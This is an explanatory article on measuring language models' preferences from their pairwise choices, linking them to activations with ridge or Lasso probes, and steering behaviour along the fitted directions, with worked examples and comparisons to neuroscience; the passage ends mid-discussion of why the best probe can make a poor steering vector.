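# Linking a language model's choices to its activations in order to understand and steer its behaviour

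## What it means to link choices to activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When a researcher gives the model two options and asks it to answer "A" or "B", those probabilities amount to a choice, and researchers can treat a pattern across many such choices as a preference. To produce each answer, the network also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone who has the model's weights can record. Several research groups now look for patterns in the activations that match the pattern in the choices, then alter the activations to see whether the choices change.

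One gamble pays $100 with a probability of 20%, $50 with 60% and nothing with 20%. Another pays $100 with 45%, $50 with 10% and nothing with 45%. Both pay $50 on average, so a model that keeps picking the second seems to like risk. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, put 3,000 questions of this form, with varying probabilities, to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google. In a separate prompt, they described one gamble at a time, asked for a single word on how appealing it was, and recorded the model's activations, a list of several thousand numbers from inside the network. Each gamble then had both a list of activations and a measure of how strongly the model's choices favoured it.

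Risk preference is a construct, a property that researchers must infer because they can't observe it directly. A preference inferred from a model's choices, rather than from what the model says about itself, is called a revealed preference. Linking those choices to activations means relating them to the numbers inside the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At every token, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. The activation at a given layer and token is the value of that vector at that point. The residual stream is the natural place to look because anything an early layer computes must pass through it to reach a later layer. This description of transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

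A direction is a vector *v* of length one in the space of activations, and the dot product *v·h* gives the position of an activation *h* along it. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict the construct from the activation. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, write theirs as

μ̂ = *w·x* + *b*

where *x* is the activation, *w* holds one weight for each of its numbers, *b* is a constant and μ̂ is the predicted utility score. (Utility scores are numbers, one per option, whose differences predict how often the model picks one option over another.) Dividing *w* by its own length turns the probe into a direction.

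Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

*h′* = *h* + *c·v*

The number *c* is the steering strength, and its sign sets the direction of steering. Its size is hard to interpret without knowing the unit, which differs between papers. Zhu and colleagues use multipliers of up to 900 on a vector of length one, while Gilg and colleagues express *c* as a fraction of the activation's usual length and report results for fractions up to 0.06.

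Since *v* has length one, *v·h′* equals *v·h* + *c*. Steering along a probe's direction therefore raises the probe's score at that layer by a fixed amount in any model. Any effect on later layers depends on the particular model and can be seen only in its output.

### The procedure in five steps

The studies differ in almost every detail, but they share an outline.

1. Measure the construct from choices. The researcher puts many two-way choices to the model and condenses them into one number per option. For Zhu and colleagues the options are gambles; for Gilg and colleagues they are 6,000 tasks, such as maths problems and requests for fiction, and the model picks which of two to carry out.

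2. Record activations for the same options. The model processes each option, and the researcher stores the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. Gilg and colleagues use the token that marks the end of the user's message, by which point the model has the whole task in view.

3. Fit one to the other. This is ordinary regression, with the activations as inputs and the numbers from step one as targets. The fitted weights, scaled to length one, are the candidate direction. Some options stay out of the fit, so that the researcher can check whether the direction also predicts preferences it had no chance to memorise.

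4. Add the fitted direction back. The model faces choices again, now with *c·v* added to its residual stream. Zhu and colleagues add the vector at every token of the prompt. Gilg and colleagues can add it over the words that describe one task and subtract it over the words that describe the other, which pushes the two options apart.

5. Test what that shows. At a minimum the choices should move the way the fit predicts, and further than they move under a random direction of the same length. A more demanding test changes the wording or the task, and also looks for side effects, meaning changes in behaviour that nobody aimed at.

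Steps one to three yield a correlation, and step four is an experiment. Most of the disagreement over this method is about how much researchers can draw from that experiment in step five.

### Why go to this trouble

Asking for a trait such as caution in the prompt usually controls a model better than steering its activations. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, using targets in personality, sentiment and language style. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 4 on a combination of hitting the target, following the instruction and reading fluently. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a plain instruction averaged 3.10, the best trained vector 2.56 and a mean-difference vector 1.98. A mean-difference vector is the average activation for text that shows the trait minus the average for text that shows its opposite.

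Much of that gap comes from narrow targets, though. For personality at its broadest level, the mean-difference vector scored 3.10 and the instruction 2.99. When the target was a specific word or phrase, the vector scored 0.05 and the instruction 3.17. A taste for risk is closer to a broad personality trait than to a specific word or phrase. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) adds a mechanical reason for the shortfall. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, which a constant vector cannot imitate. The paper's vectors, whose strength varies from token to token, compare well with prompting on some benchmarks.

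Zhu and colleagues object that prompting lacks the granularity to target a specific internal representation, and that fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) takes extensive retraining and human supervision. The objection to prompting makes more sense as a claim about the inside of the model than about fine control over its output, where the figures from Xu and colleagues are evidence against it. A prompt acts through everything its words call up in the model, so its success doesn't show which internal quantity changed. Fine-tuning has much the same limitation. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used it to give a model a risk attitude chosen in advance, but fine-tuning produces a different model, and its success doesn't show where the preference is located in the original one.

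Steering is also useful in experiments because a researcher can apply the same vector at the same strength while the model plays a gambling game and while it fills in a questionnaire about risk, then compare the effects. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with four open-weight models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. Their results bear on the last alternative, which is to build the vector from words about risk instead of from the model's choices.

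Some vectors came from descriptions of a risk-taking person or of a broader personality type, and others came from the model's own decisions in a game. The two games were the Columbia Card Task, where a player turns over cards for gain until stopping or hitting a loss, and a balloon task with the same structure. The swing for each vector was the difference in behaviour between a positive and a negative dose. It counted as real only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average swing under random directions. Vectors from descriptions met this threshold in 31 of 40 tests on the questionnaires but in none of 40 on the games. Vectors from the model's own choices met it in all 16 tests on the games, with a median swing of 42 standard deviations, but had little effect on the questionnaires.

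So a direction that makes a model describe itself as bold can fail to change how it gambles. Zhu and colleagues found a milder case of this when they subtracted activations for words like "safety" and "guarantee" from activations for words like "danger" and "gamble". The resulting vector had little effect on choices between gambles, whereas vectors fitted to behaviour changed those choices. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) offers a possible explanation. With the rest of the procedure held constant, the strongest vectors came from moments when the model was about to produce the target behaviour, and the mere presence of that behaviour in the source text did not explain why vectors worked.

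In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, however, a vector built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. A general risk preference should transfer better than that, so the vector may represent something closer to a tendency to turn over more cards.

The larger attraction is what researchers call interpretable control. A vector found by trial and error can be useful for making a model cautious, even if nobody knows what the vector represents. A direction fitted to choices has a known meaning, because positions along it correspond to measured preferences. In principle, a researcher can read the model's activations along this direction to predict a choice before the model makes it, and change them to alter the choice. An auditor could use the reading alone to estimate how a model rates a new option without running hundreds of comparisons.

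All of this depends on what the direction tracks. Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive from evaluative representations: a mind may represent ice cream as cold, which is descriptive, or as good, which is evaluative. A model that avoids harmful tasks will have activations that represent them as harmful, and a probe could predict its choices very well from those activations without detecting any liking or disliking. It is harder still to establish whether the direction is also the causal variable, the internal state through which the options affect the choice. Outsiders also cannot apply the method to a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

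### Where the idea came from

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty decades earlier. An electrode in the visual cortex may show that a neuron fires more for one kind of image than for another, but this does not establish that the animal uses that neuron to see. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review of brain stimulation studies, points out that some neurons may carry information that later stages never use. To find out whether a neuron affects behaviour, researchers have to alter its firing and observe what the animal does.

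The classic case is area MT, where neurons respond to movement in a preferred direction. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) found that chemical damage to MT impaired a monkey's judgement of motion, that its neurons were sensitive enough to account for that judgement, and that electrical stimulation could shift it. In the stimulation experiment, as Cicmil and Krug recount it, the researchers found the preferred direction of a small cluster of neurons, then showed the monkey a field of moving dots and passed 10 microamps through the electrode on a random half of the trials. The stimulation made the monkey report the preferred direction more often, on both easy and hard displays. At 80 microamps the bias disappeared and the judgements got worse. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre also removed the bias. Both findings have counterparts in language models, where too large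 a *c* degrades the output and a random direction serves as the control.

An animal does not necessarily act on a signal that an experimenter can detect in its neurons, as another case in the same review illustrates. Neurons in a neighbouring area respond both to the visual flow produced by self-motion and to signals from the balance organs. Stimulating them biased the monkeys' sense of heading when the task relied on vision but had no significant effect when it relied on balance, although the cells' tuning to balance signals was generally weak.

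Research on economic choice went through the same sequence. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how, when monkeys choose between juices, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fire at a rate that is a linear function of the value on offer. Linear probes are used to detect the same relation. Causal evidence came in 2020, from experiments that *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) summarises before reporting new ones. The monkeys saw two offers in turn. Electrical currents of 25 microamps or more biased their choices in ways consistent with a change in the value of the offers, and 125 microamps during the second offer also made the choices more erratic.

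In the newer experiments, a current of only 5 to 15 microamps during the second offer made choices more erratic without changing the relative value of the juices. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the region also takes part in comparing values. An intervention can apparently disturb a choice without changing the value of either option. The same ambiguity arises when steering a language model changes its choices, since the steering may have changed the value of an option or disturbed the choice in some other way.

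The other half of the method, measuring a hidden construct from choices alone, comes from cognitive science. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths tried to recover a person's mental picture of a category. They showed the person two objects, asked which one belonged to the category, then paired the chosen object with a new one and repeated the question many times. If people choose in proportion to how well each object fits, objects appear in the chain of choices as often as the person's own idea of the category would suggest. To test this, they taught 40 people about fish from a fish farm, whose heights clustered around either 3.66 or 4.72 cm, and then ran the procedure. The average heights it recovered were close to the true ones, but the spread tended to be too wide, perhaps because people cannot judge heights exactly.

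Zhu, Yan and Griffiths combined the two traditions in an approach they call "self-alignment". They ran the chain of choices with a language model instead of a person and gambles instead of fish, fitted the result to the model's activations, and used the fitted vector in place of the electrode.

"Alignment" here means agreement between two measurements of one model, one taken from its choices and the other from its activations. The term can be misread because in AI research it usually means agreement between a system's behaviour and human values, and Zhu and colleagues themselves open with that concern. The fit uses no human preferences. The resulting vector can steer Gemma in either direction, making it more willing to gamble with a positive multiplier and more cautious with a negative one.

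## Measuring a preference from the model's choices

A single choice shows which option a model picked but not how strongly it favoured that option. The regression on activations needs a number for every option, so researchers have to combine many answers. This requires an assumption about how a preference produces a choice. Researchers use four methods, which differ in that assumption, in how much computation they take, and in how much they rely on the model's own statements.

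### Utility scores from pairs

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, with the outcomes in both orders, to get the percentage of answers that favoured each outcome.

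To turn the percentages into scores, they used a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone devised in the 1920s for human judgements. It treats the value of an option as a quantity that varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The chooser takes whichever option has the higher value at that moment. This gives

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

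where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the two variances add up to one, the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

The fitted mean μ is an option's utility score. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so an option that the model chooses over another 84% of the time scores about one unit higher. A difference of two units corresponds to 98%. Adding ten to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

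The formula also predicts choices between pairs the model has not yet seen. If A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 98% of the time. A model's answers may not follow this pattern, so researchers hold back some pairs and check whether the scores predict them. Mazeika and colleagues found that accuracy on held-back pairs rose steadily with model size.

The main difficulty is the number of questions, since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covered every pair for a smaller set of 144 scenarios, which took 102,960 queries at ten per pair. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs. They began with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted provisional scores to the answers. They then chose new pairs whose outcomes had close scores and had appeared in few comparisons so far.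 They refitted the scores after each batch. Comparing outcomes with close scores is useful because a question with a nearly certain answer adds little information. For the same number of queries, this method gave more accurate scores than choosing pairs at random.

If a developer exposes token probabilities, a researcher can also read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) estimated how sensitive a model's purchases were to price, and found that sampled choices required roughly 20 times as many runs as probabilities to reach the same accuracy.

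Researchers can compute pairwise scores for any options they can describe in words, and can test the scores on the held-back pairs. Passing that test doesn't show that the preferences affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), each of the 28 sets of scores predicted more than 85% of held-back choices. The researchers then had models compete at a task where a win would fund either an outcome the models had ranked high or one they had ranked low, and report a gap between the models' scores and their behaviour.

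### A chain of choices

Gambles over three fixed prizes vary continuously and can't all be listed, so Zhu and colleagues adapted the chain of choices that Sanborn and Griffiths had used with people. At each step the model chooses between the current gamble *z* and a new one, *z′*, and the chosen gamble carries over to the next step. The two gambles appear in random order, and the model sees no record of its earlier choices.

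Suppose the model's preferences form a distribution π over gambles, with high values for gambles it finds appealing. The retained gambles will be samples from π if the chain satisfies a condition called detailed balance:

π(*z*) · *q*(*z′*|*z*) · *A*(*z′*,*z*) = π(*z′*) · *q*(*z*|*z′*) · *A*(*z*,*z′*)

Here *q*(*z′*|*z*) is the probability that *z′* is the newcomer when *z* is current, and *A*(*z′*,*z*) is the probability that the model accepts it. If the chain already visits gambles in proportion to π, the left side is the rate of moves from *z* to *z′* and the right side is the rate of moves back. When the two are equal for every pair, the chain enters each gamble as often as it leaves it, so the distribution stays at π.

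Zhu and colleagues drew newcomers uniformly from all possible gambles, whatever the current one was. The two *q* terms are therefore equal and cancel out:

*A*(*z′*,*z*) / *A*(*z*,*z′*) = π(*z′*) / π(*z*)

If the model's choice doesn't depend on which gamble is the newcomer, the two acceptance probabilities must also add up to one. Only one rule meets both requirements:

*A*(*z′*,*z*) = π(*z′*) / (π(*z*) + π(*z′*))

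Statisticians call this the Barker rule. If the current gamble has π = 0.3 and the proposed one has π = 0.1, the model should accept the worse gamble with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. If the two are swapped, it should accept the better gamble with probability 0.75. Moves in the two directions then balance, since 0.3 × 0.25 and 0.1 × 0.75 both equal 0.075, and the chain spends three times as long at the better gamble.

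The chain must also be able to reach any gamble from any other, and it must not return to gambles only at fixed intervals. It will then converge to π from any starting point (Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, 2010, *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*). The early steps still depend on the starting point, so researchers discard them. Successive states also resemble each other, so 3,000 steps carry less information than 3,000 independent samples.

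Psychologists had used the same formula, called the Luce rule, to model human choice since the 1950s, and it fits choices between two things well. It is also similar to the Thurstonian formula. If log π(*z*) is the utility score of *z*, the probability of accepting a new option depends only on the difference between the two options' scores, though the S-shaped curve is slightly different. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) derives the rule by assuming that a person always chooses the option that seems better, but that their sense of each option's value is noisy.

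In that derivation, small noise makes the choices nearly deterministic and raises the probabilities in the rule to some power γ greater than one, so the chain samples from π^γ instead of π. With γ = 3, the chain in the example accepts the worse newcomer only about 4% of the time, and it visits the better gamble 27 times as often as the worse one instead of 3 times. The peaks stay in the right place, but the spread is too narrow. In the extreme case, the chain moves to the best gamble it meets and stays there, so the samples don't show how the rest compare. This is why sampling settings matter. Zhu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1 so that answers followed the model's own probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the model would have given its likelier answer every time.

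Choices that break the rule altogether can be harder to detect. A model that always answers "A" accepts half of all new gambles, because their position is random, and the chain then visits all gambles equally often, as though the model were indifferent. The chain also visits three options equally often if the model always chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, even though each preference is strong. The chain converges in both cases, so convergence alone doesn't show that it has measured a preference.

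It can also be slow, since a two-way choice yields at most one bit of information. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, used the method to find which colours GPT-4 associates with objects such as lemons and chocolate. They ran four chains of 500 steps per object and judged convergence by comparing the variation between chains with the variation within them. The choice-based chains converged more slowly than chains in which GPT-4 filled in one colour value at a time. They came closest to the human colour distribution for four of the six objects, but even their best match scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

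### The price of a gamble

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with the certainty equivalent, the smallest guaranteed amount a person would accept in place of a gamble. If a gamble pays $50 on average, someone who would accept $40 instead is risk-averse, and someone who would accept no less than $60 is risk-seeking. The method takes one question per gamble, gives an answer in dollars, and doesn't require a chain to converge.

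Zhu and colleagues used the certainty equivalent as a comparison for their chain, but they measured something slightly different. They gave the model $100 and asked for the most it would pay to take part in the gamble. This buying price equals the certainty equivalent for someone who is indifferent to risk, but the two can differ for others, and people commonly ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The model also states its answer as a number, which is closer to a self-report than to a choice. A researcher could avoid this by offering the model the gamble or a sure sum, varying the sum, and finding the point where the model switches. Mazeika and colleagues did this for delayed rewards by offering $1,000 now or various amounts later.

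Stated numbers also have problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one stable dollar value per item could account for models' numerical judgements of a described person's preferences, and found that it could not. For Gemma, the prices measured preferences more coarsely than the chain did.

The two measurements agreed only in part. Zhu and colleagues fitted each to the same activations and compared the resulting vectors. The correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, close to zero at layer 10, 0.48 at layer 25 and 0.64 at layer 41. A correlation of 0.64 at best is a reason not to treat the methods as interchangeable. The low figures do not prove that the preferences themselves differ, because two regressions can weight the activations differently and still make similar predictions.

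### Separating beliefs from costs

Most decisions outside gambling tasks don't come with stated probabilities. A model may diagnose an illness because it assigns the illness a high probability, or because it treats missing the illness as very harmful even though it is unlikely. We can't tell which from the choice alone, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked for the belief and the decision separately.

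They used four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each case, the model reported the probability *p* that the patient had the condition. In a separate prompt it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Each action has an expected cost:

- diagnosing the condition costs (1 − *p*) · *c*FP, where *c*FP is the cost of a false positive
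- ruling it out costs *p* · *c*FN, where *c*FN is the cost of a false negative
- deferring costs *c*defer, whatever the truth

If a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a model should prefer diagnosing to ruling out whenever the probability of illness, *p*, exceeds 20%. Yamin and colleagues assumed that the probability of an action falls exponentially with its expected cost, and searched for the costs that made the observed decisions most likely. Only the ratios between costs are meaningful, because doubling every cost and the noise together would not change the choices.

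They then calculated the lowest-cost action in each case and counted how often the model took it. They repeated the count with the costs the models themselves reported, and again after adding the model's own probability to the decision prompt.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
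| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own priorities badly, and all of them exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The inferred costs have some advantage in this comparison because they were fitted to the decisions they are meant to explain, but the advantage is probably small because there are only three costs. A bigger worry is that some models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero easily reproduces that behaviour, so high agreement in those cases is weak evidence of how the model weighs the two errors.

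Including a probability in the prompt was meant to correct the models' beliefs, but it apparently also changed their preferences. It made the models more decisive, as if they had become more averse to deferring. When Yamin and colleagues gave models the true probabilities, the improvement they predicted from better beliefs alone correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvement. The correlation was 0.75 when they allowed the preferences to change too.

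The method depends on the reported probability being close to whatever the model uses when it decides. Adding random errors of about 10% to the probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%, which suggests that random noise has little effect. A systematic difference between what the model reports and what it acts on could matter more. Yamin and colleagues say that their costs describe behaviour, not the internal mechanism behind it.

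### Checking the numbers

The order of the options can affect the model's choice, so it is the most obvious thing to check. GPT-4o answers "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, and still answers "A" when the two swap places. It chooses $10,000 over the car in either order, and chooses the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model repeats a letter when it is indifferent between the options but has to pick one. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utility scores noticeably better at predicting held-out choices.

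That reading works for GPT-4o because large enough stakes change its answer, but it doesn't work for every model. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how models choose between offers as booking agents, found that some stick to a position whatever the offers are. With five offers, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first 61% of the time, while models that responded to the offers chose the first 2–10% of the time. Averaging over orders removes the bias from the scores of a model that sticks to a position, but leaves almost no preference to measure.

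Repeat runs show how much of a score is due to chance. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, changing the temperature barely affected GPT-4o's scores, which correlated above 0.99, but changing the number of repeats had a larger effect. Another check is transitivity, which means that a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, scores also correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, altered punctuation and spelling, and rephrased questions. They remained consistent even when the question followed a long software engineering log.

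*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* adds stricter conditions for treating token probabilities as evidence of preference. If an option improves gradually from clearly worse than a reference to clearly better, the odds of the model choosing it over the reference must pass through 50–50. The odds between two options should also stay the same when a third option changes.

### Choices that only look human

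A model can resemble a cautious human in one task but behave quite differently in a close variant. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, using the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite, yet people will pay only a small sum to play.

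Most models also named a small sum. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models gave a finite bid, with a median of $10. When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes it worth $21 on average, 26 of the 28 bid in line with that expected value. Many models therefore offered more for the limited game, even though a limit can only make the game worse. A plausible explanation is that they calculate the expected value when it is finite and give a reasonable-looking number when it isn't.

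Asking the models to imagine being human helped in 23 of 112 comparisons and made no difference in 73. Training models to follow instructions lowered about half of their bids but moved only 10 of 42 response patterns closer to the human one.

Huang and colleagues took their standard of human behaviour from earlier literature and did not run people through the same prompts. Their result also concerns resemblance to humans, and a model could have a real preference that works differently from a human one. The problem for measurement is that someone who had seen only the original game would have recorded the model as cautious about risk, and that record would not have predicted its bids in a nearly identical game.

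### Are the preferences stable?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue more broadly against inferring preferences from a model's answers. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions about values, and changed only the order of the answer scale or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

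Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues, who had calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose the midpoint every time. When they removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared. They think such rankings are largely a product of how researchers ask the question.

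The pattern appears in more than one model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and the models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time when asked directly about their values. In concrete scenarios, some models, including recent versions of Llama, mostly gave a definite answer, while others almost never did.

Supporters of forced choice can reasonably reply that their method already allows for indifference. If GPT-4o had no leaning, its answers should average 50–50 over the two orders, and no ranking should emerge. Khan and colleagues also compared each pair in both orders, and a ranking emerged anyway. GPT-4o may have both a slight leaning and a strong trained habit of calling all lives equal, in which case each format measures something real. But a forced choice provides very little evidence about whether the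 leaning would persist when the model could decline to choose.

Khan and colleagues say that stability may hold in specific circumstances and that their work doesn't invalidate such evaluations. Later work supports this more limited position. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compared models' judgements of how risky a situation was with the decisions they then made, across three tasks, and found consistency in only some models. In *PriceBench*, changing the format affected the strength of models' preferences but not their direction. Scores fitted to choices between two offers also predicted 42–52% of choices among five, compared with 20% for guessing.

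Testing scores from one format against choices from another is especially useful before analysing the activations. If a score partly reflects the answer scale or a tendency to pick the first option, a regression on the activations can fit those effects too, and the resulting direction will mix them with the preference.

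## Fitting the link and choosing which direction to add

Once each option has a utility score, the researcher needs an activation to pair with each score. A model computes a different activation for each prompt, token and layer, so the researcher must choose which one to record.

### What to record

The choice question is a poor prompt to record activations from because it contains two options. The activation at its end reflects both options, their order and the letter the model is about to give, so a regression could predict choices very well just by detecting the coming "A" or "B". Zhu and colleagues and Gilg and colleagues avoid this by recording from a prompt that contains a single option.

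Zhu and colleagues ask the model how appealing the gamble is. This makes the activation more likely to contain an evaluation, but it may be the evaluation the model would state rather than the one behind its choices. Gilg and colleagues give the model only the task, which avoids that problem but relies on the model evaluating the task unprompted. Both studies take the activations and the choices from different prompts, so the link depends on the model representing an option by itself much as it does next to an alternative.

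Activations are usually taken from the last token, because those at earlier tokens don't reflect the whole option. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the last token with two alternatives, using probes that separate true from false answers and positive from negative reviews. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random example from one class scores higher than one from the other (random guessing gives 0.5). Scoring every token with the same probe and keeping the highest score lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. Averaging the activations over the text changed AUROC much less.

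The best layer for a direction depends on whether it is used to predict choices or to steer them. In Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, Gilg and colleagues found that probes predicted preferences best at layer 32, but steering had its largest effect at layer 23 and worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. The best layer for steering can also vary with the task. When Zhu and colleagues steered with the vector from their chain of choices, layer 39 was best for changing choices between gambles and layer 8 was best for changing ratings of everyday risks.

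The gap between prediction and steering probably arises because a probe only needs the information to be present, while a steering vector has to be added early enough for later layers to use it. A late layer may still contain an evaluation that the model has already used.

Trying many layers and reporting the best one exaggerates the effect, because that layer's score is partly luck. Gilg and colleagues used 50 pairs of tasks to choose layer 23, then measured the effect on 150 pairs that they sampled separately.

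### Ridge and Lasso

The regression chooses the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* to match the utility scores μ. Gilg and colleagues' probe has a weight for each of the 5,376 numbers in a Gemma-3-27B activation, but they fitted it to only 4,000 tasks. With more weights than tasks, infinitely many choices of weights reproduce every score exactly, including its noise. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights.

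Gilg and colleagues used ridge regression, which minimises

average of (μ − *w·x* − *b*)² + α · (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

Zhu and colleagues used Lasso, which penalises absolute values instead of squares:

average of (μ − *w·x* − *b*)² + α · (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

In both ridge and lasso, a larger α gives smaller weights. Ridge rarely makes any weight exactly zero, but lasso makes many of them zero, so the lasso vector uses only some of the activation's coordinates.

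A Lasso vector seems easier to interpret because it keeps only some coordinates, but which ones it keeps can be arbitrary. Suppose two coordinates are near-copies of each other, and the utility score rises by one whenever both rise by one. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all predict equally well, and they have the same Lasso penalty because their absolute values add up to one. Lasso can then give all the weight to whichever coordinate tracks the scores slightly better in this sample, and a new sample of gambles could reverse the result. Ridge divides the weight evenly because its penalty is 0.5 for the even split and 1 for each of the other two.

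This hardly matters for prediction, because the two coordinates almost always change together in ordinary activations, but it matters for steering, because adding (1, 0) changes one without the other. It may also partly explain why the vectors that Zhu and colleagues fitted to the chain and to the stated prices correlated so weakly at some layers.

Lasso also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the coordinate system changes the direction Lasso finds in activation space, whereas ridge still finds the same one. Lasso therefore makes most sense when individual coordinates are meaningful, which there is no general reason to expect in the residual stream.

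Researchers also have to set the penalty α. Gilg and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that best predicted 1,000 tasks outside the fit. Zhu and colleagues used a penalty of 10, which is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations, and that scale varies widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

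Ridge has an exact solution:

*w* = (*C* + α*I*)⁻¹ *k*

Here *C* is the covariance matrix of the activations, *I* is the identity matrix, and *k* lists the covariance of each coordinate with the utility score. When α is very large, *w* points along *k*, so each coordinate's weight is proportional to its covariance with the score. When α is small, the inverse of *C* also corrects for correlations among the coordinates. So α affects both the direction of *w* and how well it predicts the score.

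The direction is less stable than the utility scores. Gilg and colleagues drew their tasks from five sources and repeated the fit five times, leaving out one source each time. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.93 or higher. The new directions had cosines of between 0.71 and 0.96 with the original, the lowest being an angle of about 45 degrees. Gilg and colleagues do not claim that their direction is the only one, and several probes at right angles to each other also predicted preferences on similar tasks.

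### What a fit has to beat

The main test of a probe is how well it predicts scores for options it was not fitted on. Gilg and colleagues used 1,000 tasks to set α and kept another 1,000 for a final test. They also took the test scores from a separate run of choices, so that fitting chance patterns in the first run would not improve the probe's test result.

A random split isn't always enough, because options can resemble each other. Sadeghi and Becker used a set of questions with about seven true or false answers each, and kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. Gambles are harder to separate, because one with a 45% chance of $100 is almost the same as one with a 46% chance. A random split therefore leaves a nearly identical gamble in the data used for fitting for most test gambles. Holding out a whole region of gambles would be stricter. The equivalent for tasks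 is to hold out a topic, as Gilg and colleagues did for each of 14 topics in turn.

Researchers also need baselines. One is a probe fitted to shuffled scores, which shows how well the procedure does when there is nothing to find. Another is a regression on a plain description of the option. Two probabilities fully describe a gamble over three fixed prizes, so a regression on those two numbers might predict the scores as well as thousands of activations. If it did, the probe could be detecting the odds rather than the model's preference for them. When the options are tasks, a text encoder (a separate model that turns text into vectors) can supply the description.

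A probe that beats these baselines shows that the activations contain information about the preference. It leaves open which direction to add.

### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates and the options fall into two classes, liked and disliked. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they mostly rise and fall together. On average, liked options are 1 higher than disliked ones on the first coordinate and equal to them on the second, so the mean difference is *d* = (1, 0).

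The first coordinate alone separates the classes poorly because the gap between them is no bigger than the spread within each. But most of that spread also appears in the second coordinate, so a probe can subtract it. Taking the first coordinate minus 0.9 times the second leaves the gap at 1 and cuts the variance to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. If the activations are normally distributed, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

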